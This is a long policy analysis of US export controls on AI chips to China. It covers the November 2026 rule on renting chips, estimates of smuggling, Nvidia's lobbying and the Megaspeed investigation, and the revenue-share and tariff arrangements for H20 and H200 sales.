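News reports disagreed about when the rule would take effect. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) said it would take effect in 90 days. CyberScoop's report, Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), said companies with pending or ongoing sales had 90 days to get licences. Under its text, the rule took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026. Data centres that were already selling significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies before that date have 90 days, until 17 February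 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster adds that certain shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance.

The firm also says the rule contains "contestable" claims about whether some earlier deals of this kind were legal. If BIS acts on those claims, data centre operators that relied on its older opinions will probably object.

### How chips get to China anyway

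Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, and the available estimates measure different things. The narrowest uses trade records for a single route, from Malaysia to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers could create such a gap by giving Malaysian customs a false description or destination, but it could also arise legally, because countries classify and value goods differently.

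*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel, Sherman and others, 2026), from the chip research company SemiAnalysis, gives a much larger estimate. It puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 and its share of the server draw a little over a kilowatt, so this would be very roughly a million chips. The $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian records would buy about 80,000, assuming $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server. Other routes and other years could explain some of the difference, but the two estimates are too far apart for either to be a firm basis for policy.

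Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks smuggled and remotely rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The Singapore-based company Megaspeed spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers and rented their computing power to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. If Grunewald is about right, the November rule addresses a major source of China's computing power, though the size of that source depends on the split between smuggling and renting.

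The methods are mostly ordinary commercial fraud. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that traces illicit networks, describes purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and companies whose ownership is hard to follow. American prosecutors allege much the same:

- A California business owner helped smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers containing Nvidia parts to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.
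- A Thai company helped route Nvidia chips to Alibaba, in a case that The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* mentions.
- A Chinese businessman used front companies to hide the fact that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the case, announced in December 2026, also involves employees of the American server maker Super Micro.

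In the last case, the defendants allegedly kept replica servers to show American inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. This suggests that at least some inspections were happening, but that counting servers in a warehouse was not enough to detect smuggling. These allegations don't show how much smuggling goes undetected.

Convictions can also come years after the violations. The software company Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 to selling chip design tools to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021. The Justice Department has been investigating since 2022 whether Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, supplied China's largest chip manufacturer through a South Korean subsidiary.

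BIS is a small agency for this job. Congress gave it $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year to cover every kind of controlled product, while Megaspeed alone bought about 24 times that much in Nvidia servers. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed buyers in China. American exporters are liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, where their chips were going, which gives them a reason not to ask too many questions. The November rule is meant to address this by requiring exporters, chip factories and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. That gives BIS more help, but from companies that lose sales when they find a problem.

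Smuggling in the 1980s also depended on a price gap between countries, but that gap narrowed once MITI's controls raised prices outside the United States. With AI chips, a ban that works makes them scarcer in China and raises the smuggler's profit, so enforcement has to get stronger just to keep smuggling at the same level. People can also rent AI chips and use them from another country, which was impossible with the DRAMs covered by the 1986 price floors.

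### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The best evidence that the controls have lasted is China's shortage of chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), another Epoch AI analysis, estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. Its chips are slower and it makes far fewer of them. Huawei plans to improve each chip, connect more of them together and develop better software, but Somala and Bye think export controls restrict its most important ways of expanding and that it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

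Some evidence suggests the controls have affected AI models too. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. He named export controls as one cause and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one) as another. Chinese chips and their software are also still maturing. Since these causes operate together, we can't attribute the whole nine months to the controls.

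Chinese chip makers are taking over their home market, as critics of the controls predicted. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect domestic chips to replace nearly all of Nvidia's and AMD's sales there, with Huawei and Cambricon gaining most. But 90 percent of a market that is short of chips can still be a small number of chips, and China had been trying to build an independent chip industry since at least 2014, eight years before the controls. The controls probably gave Chinese chip makers more customers sooner. It is much less clear that the controls gave them better technology, since the same rules cut them off from the best chipmaking machines and memory.

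The two sets of findings also seem hard to reconcile, since a country with a twenty-fifth of the chip output might be expected to lag by more than nine months. One explanation is that following takes fewer resources than leading, because developers can copy methods that others have already found. Another is that Chinese developers have been using large numbers of American chips. Grunewald's estimate fits the second explanation. If it is right, the measured lag understates what well-enforced controls could do, because the controls of 2022–26 did not really test strict enforcement.

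The size of the lag matters more than the market shares to people who support the controls on safety grounds. Amodei wants the controls to gain time for building powerful AI carefully, and nine months, the top of Ahmed's range, would not be much time.

### What has lasted and what has not

The table applies the first section's test of durability, whether a control still restricts its original targets, to each limit.

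| Limit | In force | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Connection-speed test | October 2022 to November 2023 | BIS replaced it with stricter tests |
| Presumed refusal of chips as fast as the H100 | October 2022 to January 2026 | BIS moved to case-by-case review |
| Licences for Chinese-owned companies abroad | Since November 2023 | Unclear in practice from May 2025 to May 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Since December 2024 | Still in force, except for memory built into licensed chips |
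| Worldwide limits of the AI Diffusion Rule | Never enforced | BIS removed most of them in November 2026 |
| Block on the H20 | April to August 2025 | BIS approved sales for a share of the revenue |
| Large-scale renting | Since 19 November 2026 | Existing providers have until February 2027 to get licences |

The framework has lasted fairly well so far. The second Trump administration could have dropped the licensing requirement, and it did drop the Diffusion Rule within four months of taking office. But it kept the China controls, confirmed in 2026 that they apply to Chinese companies everywhere, and extended them to renting chips, which the Biden administration had tried to restrict only in a rule that never took effect. At the same time, it let China buy better chips.

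The individual limits have been much less durable, and the most important one, on chips as fast as the H100, lasted a little over three years. Its replacement still bars legal sales of Nvidia's newest chips to China. If BIS leaves the new 21,000 limit alone, it will become stricter each year as the best chips improve. But there is little reason to expect BIS to do so, since it tightened the limits on what Nvidia may sell to China in 2022, 2023 and April 2025, then loosened them in August 2025 and January 2026.

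Enforcement is the weakest part of the controls. If SemiAnalysis and Grunewald are even roughly right, the controls made advanced chips more expensive and harder to get in China, but many of the targeted companies got them anyway. By the first section's test, that counts against durability even in the years when the written rules were strictest.

*Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), a note by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, considers two futures, one in which Washington bargains with the controls and one in which it enforces them robustly. Rhodium thinks a path between the two is more likely. The renting rule will be an early indication of which path Washington takes. On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the rule (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). Companies have until 19 January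 2027 to submit comments, and Morrison Foerster names the 12 million threshold and the way BIS adds data centres together as key issues for comment.

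## Has the chip industry captured AI chip controls?

Nvidia has gained a lot from Washington since mid-2025, but it has not set the terms of AI chip controls the way chip makers and computer makers together set the terms of the 1991 agreement with Japan. The government restricted Nvidia's chips in 2022, 2023 and April 2025 against the company's interests. It then agreed to let two of them into China after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump several times. The most serious evidence of capture concerns enforcement. Members of Congress are investigating whether Nvidia got the Commerce Department to hold back an inquiry into Megaspeed, a customer that officials suspect of diverting chips to China.

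### Who wants what

Nvidia, AMD and toolmakers lose sales under the controls. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, a newsletter article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, puts Nvidia's lost sales in China at an estimated $50 billion. Toolmakers had already complained about the Huawei restrictions in 2020.

Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon buy AI chips in bulk and rent out computing power. While chips are scarce, they gain if fewer go to China. But they also run data centres abroad, so they have less reason to welcome the November 2026 rule on renting to Chinese-owned companies. Anthropic also needs scarce chips, and it competes with Chinese developers. It lobbies on export controls and AI safety standards, among other subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its safety argument may still be right, but it has a commercial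 interest in the controls.

Some supporters neither buy nor sell chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and American Compass, a conservative think tank, have lobbied together to give American buyers priority.

Federal law requires companies to disclose what they spend on lobbying. Nvidia spent $640,000 in 2024 and $4.95 million in 2025, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The table below adds 2026 figures from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

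| Company | 2025 ($ million) | April–June 2026 ($ million) | Main interest in the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 4.95 | 1.25 | Sells the restricted chips |
| Amazon | 17.89 | 4.36 | Buys chips and rents out computing power |
| Microsoft | 9.36 | 2.69 | Buys chips and rents out computing power |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.97 | Buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers |
| OpenAI | 2.99 | 1.20 | Buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers |

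The SIA spent $1 million a year in the mid-1980s, or roughly $3 million in today's money. Nvidia alone spent about two-thirds more than that in 2025. The real difference is probably smaller, because the SIA's figure excludes its members' own spending and Nvidia's covers energy, antitrust and defence as well as chips. The stakes have grown far more than the spending. If the $50 billion estimate is right, Nvidia stood to recover about $10,000 in sales for every dollar it spent on lobbying, so Olson would expect one company to pay for the campaign alone.

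Lobbying spending has kept rising. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news arm of a government watchdog, found that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $7.5 million between July and September 2026, 23 percent more than in the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the previous quarter, more than the $4.4 million in the table, probably because POGO also counts reports from hired lobbying firms.

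Anthropic now spends more on lobbying than Nvidia does, so AI safety campaigner Brendan Steinhauser's claim to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation" is not true of chip controls. But lobbying reports list subjects but not positions and don't break down spending by subject, so they don't show how much either company spent lobbying on chips.

Nvidia's (2026) lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026 listed three chip bills. The Chip Security Act would require chip makers to build in a way to check a chip's location, the Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to renting chips, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say over sales to China. Nvidia's lobbyists contacted the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the National Security Council and other White House offices. Four of the five lobbyists had previously worked for Congress or a federal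 agency. One had been legislative director to Michael McCaul, who chaired the House committee that oversees export controls.

Nvidia stepped up its lobbying after the controls had already hurt it by stopping its H20 sales (Zafar, 2025, *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*). In the 1980s, by contrast, the lobbying came before the policy.

### Huang's access to Trump

Huang lobbies in person, as the SIA's chief executives did in the 1980s, but he deals directly with the president. He also holds one of the White House advisory posts the administration has given to technology executives, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

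Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Huang to meet Trump at Mar-a-Lago, the president's Florida club, in April 2025, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The government restricted the H20 that month, so access to Trump did not protect the chip at first. Huang met Trump several times that year, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* credits him with results, since Trump relaxed the ban in July and "lifted it in December". "Lifted" is too strong, because Nvidia's newest chips are still barred from China.

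Trump had other reasons to relax the ban. The members of Congress cite a Financial Times report from July 2025 in which Lutnick linked the H20 decision to a deal with China. The administration also wanted American chips to dominate foreign markets, as Nvidia did. Nvidia's success is weak evidence of capture because officials already wanted what it asked for.

Two financial connections have added to the suspicion. Huang confirmed to senators in December 2026 that Nvidia had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. The donation came a couple of months before Trump allowed H200 sales, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Trump also holds millions of dollars of Nvidia stock, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently. The timing of the donation deserves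 investigation, but it does not show that the money bought the decision.

Better evidence of capture would be a record of security officials opposing the sales and being overruled. The members of Congress say in their letter that officials may have overruled national security recommendations about Huang and Megaspeed, and they ask the administration to preserve its records on chip exports.

### Nvidia's case for selling abroad

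Huang (2026) said in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. He also said that open models, whose developers release the weights for anyone to use, help researchers improve AI safety.

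The argument for selling abroad depends on software. Developers write programs for the chips they have, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes time and money. If foreign developers use Nvidia's chips, they will probably keep buying them and help fund the next generation. If Washington cuts them off, they will write for Huawei's chips, and Huawei can then sell a complete system to other countries. Junkins of Texas Instruments made much the same argument about Japanese customers in 1991.

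The most immediate problem with this argument is the shortage of chips. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Hates the GAIN AI Act*, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out that advanced chips were scarce worldwide, so every chip sold abroad was one that American companies could not use. Huang wants to put American buyers first and also supply the world, but he cannot fully do both until factories catch up with demand.

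Another difficulty is that China's government wanted an independent chip industry long before the controls, and Chinese companies could use Nvidia's chips while they wait for domestic ones. Selling to China would probably delay the switch to Chinese chips but is much less likely to prevent it.

Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Senator Elizabeth Warren also asked whether Nvidia had accurately described the risk of Chinese military use in its licence applications. Huang said the company had argued that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. That answer weakens the rest of his case. If the Chinese military will not rely on chips that Washington can cut off, commercial developers have some of the same reason to be wary, although many will accept the risk to get better chips.

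None of this addresses the safety case for the controls. If a developer trains a dangerous model, the number of chips it had matters far more than whether they came from Nvidia or Huawei.

### The GAIN AI Act

The clearest fight between chip sellers and chip buyers came in 2025, over the GAIN AI Act. The bill would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It would have worked almost like a ban during a shortage, when American customers would buy the whole supply, and had little effect in a glut. *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that in late 2024 Nvidia's newest chips were sold out for about the next 12 months.

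Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, led the effort. The Senate added his proposal to the annual defence bill, which it passed by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October 2025 (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). The House version did not include the measure, so whether it became law depended on negotiations between the two chambers.

Microsoft and Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the bill, while Nvidia and the SIA opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025). Amazon reportedly backed it too, according to Shanthi M's *Did Amazon And Microsoft Just Turn On Nvidia*. The SIA, which had warned Washington in the 1980s about depending on a foreign rival's chips, was now resisting a limit on chip sales to a foreign rival.

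Opponents of the GAIN AI Act had arguments that did not depend on Nvidia's profits. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* said the bill would bring back key features of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had dropped because of fears about its effect on American chip makers. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* said the bill could damage the US lead in AI that it was meant to protect.

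The White House decided the fate of the GAIN AI Act, or at least made the decision much easier. In September, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, urged Republican senators to drop it. The administration wanted to flood global markets with American chips and had recently made deals over chip sales to China, according to a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). In November, other officials asked Congress to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025).

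Lawmakers left the measure out of the final defence bill in early December. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a "massive lobbying win". Nvidia got what it wanted, but the Republican Congress might have dropped the measure without Nvidia's lobbying, because a Republican president opposed it. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reported that supporters of tighter controls planned to try again with another bill, the SAFE Act.

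Five days after Bloomberg's report, Trump announced the H200 sales. The rule that followed in January 2026 kept part of the bill's idea, but it left the companies that wanted to sell to China to certify that their sales would not delay American orders.

In 1990 the US government left chip makers and computer makers to work out a compromise, but in 2025 nobody made Nvidia bargain with Microsoft because the White House had already taken a side.

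### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips since June 2024, according to a letter from members of Congress that the Senate Banking Committee published. American investigators suspect that some of the chips went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The official account comes from a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The disputed claims come from press reports, including AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026), a Reuters story.

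| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation into Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; American and Singaporean officials inspect its site and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang | Joint statement |
| After the inspection | The Justice Department takes the lead in the criminal investigation | Joint statement |
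| August 2025 | Nvidia contacts Commerce investigators directly and asks to meet one of them | A Commerce official, speaking to Reuters |
| After Nvidia's contacts | Commerce suspends or changes its own investigation | Press reports that members of Congress cite |

The affair became public in late October 2026, when the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials thought Jensen Huang was the target of a Chinese spying operation. Jensen Huang acknowledged a close personal relationship with Alice Huang. Officials reportedly suspect that she passed information about Nvidia's technology to Chinese intelligence. China denies that she is a spy. Jensen Huang testified that he had never given her sensitive information, had not believed she was a Chinese agent and had received no warning about her from the government.

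Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, noted that Nvidia's chair had said the board "does not intend" to bring him back. The board reinstated him days later, on 23 November. Nvidia said in its announcement that input from senior American officials had made the board confident his return posed no security risk. Trump says he pushed for the reinstatement. A committee of independent directors is still investigating.

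On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers that contained Nvidia's chips. It was his first public acknowledgement of smuggling, which he and Nvidia had long denied, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a complicated supply chain in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell finished machines to data centres. Warren accused him of having lied when he said that Nvidia had no evidence of diversion. He replied that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

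Huang told senators that Nvidia grew suspicious when Megaspeed would not let its staff look inside some boxes during a site visit. NPR reports that he learned of the government's investigation in 2024, while The Straits Times reports that he first learned in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. Both could be true. If he knew of an investigation in 2024, Nvidia may have kept selling to Megaspeed for months while he knew that the government suspected its customer.

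### The inquiry into the Commerce Department

The members of Congress are also asking why Commerce acted as it did, and they want records of contacts between Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. Those contacts include a reported call about Singapore's detention of a Megaspeed executive. When Nvidia approached the investigators in August 2025, it told them Kessler had said it could, according to the Commerce official who spoke to Reuters. Nvidia says it consults officials to answer their questions and ask for guidance.

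The joint statement does not settle the central allegation. The departments said that Justice took the lead after the June inspection, but they gave no date and did not mention Nvidia's contacts in August. Justice may have taken over for the normal reason that the evidence pointed to a crime, and Commerce may still have stopped its own work because Nvidia complained.

On the day of the hearing, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported a broader allegation that Commerce investigators had taken their cases to the FBI because Lutnick and others were interfering. Dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips nearly stopped in 2025, according to the passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). A former official said "cases died inside Commerce".

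BIS says it enforces the rules "strictly by the book". The departments say prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump, and that Commerce's penalties in export cases have risen eighteenfold. The insiders could still be right, because if investigators did take their cases to the FBI, prosecutions could continue while Commerce's own work stalled. But the insiders are anonymous, and officials who lose arguments inside a department often think their superiors acted improperly.

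Several committees are pursuing the matter. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), the senior Democrats on two tax committees also question whether Commerce properly checked the Chinese companies it approved to buy chips. Some of these companies reportedly had no presence at their listed addresses. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce* shows that Republicans are asking questions too. Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December.

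### How strong is the evidence of capture?

Much of the record suggests that the chip industry has not captured AI chip controls. A captured agency would not have closed the gap that Nvidia's A800 and H800 exploited in 2023, or stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. In November 2026 BIS also restricted large-scale chip renting, which will probably lose Nvidia some customers in Southeast Asia. AI developers have not captured the controls either. In June 2026 Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic, and Axios reports that Anthropic's models went offline while the company negotiated.

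The decisions on the H20 and H200 fit the definition better, because Nvidia asked for them and they let China buy chips the rules were meant to deny it. But the White House chose them as part of its own economic strategy, and BIS's mission includes economic aims. The defeat of the GAIN AI Act is similar, because Nvidia and the White House both opposed the bill and it is hard to tell how much either depended on the other. These are signs of strong influence, but they don't show that Nvidia set the terms.

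Enforcement is different because officials cannot easily defend dropping a smuggling case as economic policy. Nobody in the administration argues that smuggled chips help American leadership. If Commerce did shelve the Megaspeed inquiry because Nvidia asked, that would be capture by any reasonable definition, even with no change to the published rules. In 1993, by contrast, Micron openly got the Commerce Department to refuse South Korea's offer, and historians could trace the decision through public filings. Contacts between a company's lawyer and an under secretary leave much less for outsiders to find, and these came to light only because of a scandal.

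### Can a scandal do what the 1985 slump did?

During the 1985 slump, the SIA had losses that Congress could see, and Congress was already angry with Japan. Supporters of AI chip controls had no equivalent until November 2026, but now both parties are angry. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, as saying of advanced chips going to China that the "door must be slammed shut". Warren, the senior Democrat, agreed that the Chinese military should not get American AI technology. James Q. Wilson's account of how policies with scattered benefits succeed suggests that new rules will come soon.

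Supporters also have bills to push for, as the SIA had a petition to file in 1985. The bills in Nvidia's lobbying report would cover chip tracking, chip rentals and chip sales to China. But the SIA's petition set a legal deadline for officials to respond. Congress has no such deadline, and any bill it doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The annual defence bill comes closest to a deadline, but lawmakers dropped the GAIN AI Act from last year's.

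The slump also gave chip makers a strong reason to keep lobbying until they had an agreement, because they lost money month after month in 1985. Nobody is losing money like that over the Megaspeed affair. Security officials and advocacy groups will continue to care about it, but senators may lose interest once the hearings end.

The stock market also creates pressure in the opposite direction. In 1985, the chip makers' losses supported their case for the policy they wanted. When Huang resigned, AI shares fell, and Trump pressed for his return. Investors who lose money when Nvidia is in trouble have a reason to want the affair over quickly, and there are far more of them than there were Micron shareholders.

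The scandal will probably also have a limited effect because it concerns smuggling, to which the obvious responses are more inspectors, tracking and penalties. Huang has already offered some of this, including a chief compliance officer and Fleet Intelligence, software to help detect smuggling. Congress could adopt all of these measures and still let Nvidia sell H200s to China under licence, which would make the controls harder to evade without making them stricter.

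## Have AI chip controls been traded away?

The US government has traded away some AI chip controls since mid-2025, though it still bars sales of Nvidia's newest chips to China. It dropped a licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets, and it let Nvidia sell China two restricted chips in return for a share of the proceeds. China then rejected most of the chips BIS had licensed, so Chinese companies got far less computing power, and the US Treasury far less money, than the licensed sales would have provided.

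### Concessions from China

China processes most of the world's rare earths, metals used to make the strong magnets in electric motors, aircraft and missiles. The Congressional Research Service lists limits on exports of these magnets among the ways China has retaliated against American export controls.

In 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed a licence to sell it to China. BIS withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies. This fits the definition of trading a control away, because a supply of magnets doesn't change what a Chinese chip designer can do with the software.

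In the government's defence, BIS had imposed the requirement only weeks earlier, during a trade fight, and officials may have wanted it mainly as something to give back. If so, the exchange returned both countries roughly to where they had started. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials imposed a control for leverage or because the sale is dangerous. The next time BIS calls a product a security risk, China has reason to ask what concession would get the control lifted.

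The two governments made a similar exchange in November 2025. About six weeks earlier, BIS had issued a rule extending its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its lists. It suspended that rule for a year, and China suspended a new set of rare-earth controls in return. Because the lists name individual companies, the suspension let listed firms keep buying through subsidiaries that BIS had not listed.

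The Congressional Research Service also cites reports that BIS held back new actions against China during the tariff talks. This kind of concession is hard to prove, since outsiders never see a rule that BIS decides not to issue. It could still do as much damage as a published change, because Nvidia and its customers have found a way around each limit within months, so the limits get weaker if BIS stops updating them.

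### Money from Nvidia

BIS blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then approved them that August on condition that the government received 15 percent of the proceeds. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308 chip. The H20 approval may also have been part of a deal with China, since the Commerce Secretary reportedly linked the two in July. In December, Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in exchange for 25 percent of the proceeds.

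House committees questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, behind closed doors on 1 December 2026, and he described how he and Trump had arrived at the 25 percent figure. Trump first asked for 50 percent, Huang suggested 15, and Trump then decided on 25, which Huang accepted, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Huang also said that Nvidia would pay 25 percent on its more advanced Blackwell chips if the government asked. By his account, the two men haggled over a price, and the military risk of the H200 does not seem to have affected it.

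The government may never have collected its share of the H20 sales. Huang said Nvidia had paid the government no fee or share of revenue before the H200 arrangement, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026).

The H200 decision was the larger of the two concessions. Nvidia could sell the H20 to China freely until April 2025, so the August approval restored access that Washington had removed a few months earlier, whereas China had never had legal access to the H200.

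| Control | What Washington did | What it received | Traded away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for chip-design software | Withdrew the requirement, July 2025 | Chinese licences for rare-earth magnets | Yes, but BIS had only just imposed it |
| Restrictions on companies half owned by listed firms | Suspended the rule for a year, November 2025 | A pause in new Chinese rare-earth controls | Yes, while the suspension lasts |
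| New control actions | Reportedly held them back, 2025 | Calmer tariff talks | Probably, but hard to prove |
| Block on the H20 | Approved sales, August 2025 | A promised 15 percent, and reportedly part of a deal with China | Yes |
| Presumed refusal of the H200 | Moved to case-by-case review, January 2026 | 25 percent | Largely, though officials also gave an economic reason |
| Ban on Blackwell and newer chips | Kept it | Nothing | No |

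### Why the chips go through the United States

Two laws limit the US government's ability to charge a company for permission to export. Article I of the Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports, though it allows fees that pay for a service. The export control statute forbids BIS to collect fees for considering or issuing a licence. A 15 percent share of H20 sales seemed to conflict with both, because it was a charge on exports and a condition of the licence.

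The government built the H200 terms around an import tariff. Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips and could ship them straight to China, but BIS reviews licences case by case only for chips shipped from the United States after an independent American laboratory has tested them. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for the same chips if they are shipped from another country. An exporter therefore has to bring the chips into the United States first, and the government charges a 25 percent tariff when they arrive.

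The tariff rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, the national security law that chip makers did not use in the 1980s. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, it applies to a narrow group of advanced chips that are not for use in the United States, so American data centres do not pay it. Nvidia would owe $7,500 at the border on a chip worth $30,000. The Treasury collects this as an import duty, although Nvidia imports the chip only to re-export it.

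This arrangement is easier to defend in court than a share of export revenue, because Congress has given the president power over import duties and the laboratory test provides a security reason for importing the chips first. But Section 232 covers imports that threaten national security, which is an odd way to describe chips that soon leave for China. The timing doesn't help the government's case either. Trump announced the 25 percent fee on 8 December 2025, but the Commerce Secretary didn't send him the report justifying the tariff until 22 December, according to the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).

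Huang made the government's position harder to defend when he called the 25 percent a "licensing fee for inspecting the technology", because the statute forbids licensing fees. The charge also does not depend on what the inspection costs. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo, which made it a tax rather than a payment for services.

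The companies that pay the fee are the most obvious plaintiffs to challenge it, but they have little reason to sue. Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift for us". He told the committees that Nvidia would comply with such a fee if the government adopted it through proper procedures and applied it to the whole industry. Critics who object on security grounds would struggle to show a court that the fee itself had harmed them.

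Most of the visible opposition has therefore come from Congress. When the H20 deal became public, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either." After Huang's testimony, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the administration of putting national security "up for sale".

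Republicans have also acted. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee used the export control statute to publish the licence records for China. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the law's history. The bills that would let Congress review or block chip sales to China could do more than a lawsuit over the fee, because a court that struck down the fee might leave the licences in place, letting Nvidia sell the same chips without paying it.

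### How many chips reached China

Companies asked to send China 3.4 million AI chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, including nearly 580,000 H200s. The approved total is not far below the one million chips that the Institute for Progress thought the January rule could allow.

Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Stacy Rasgon, an analyst who follows Nvidia, did not think the approvals looked indiscriminate, because BIS had approved only about one chip in four. BIS said that several agencies take part in its decisions, but Chris McGuire, a former US official, doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the car maker BYD. These four companies account for 31 percent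 of the approved chips, and all are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the department added some of them only after BIS had approved their licences.

Very few of these chips had shipped by the summer. The records marked the shipments "approved, not shipped" as of 11 May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August Nvidia disclosed its first H200 sales to China, which made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue that quarter. The company also wrote off $400 million of H200s it could not sell.

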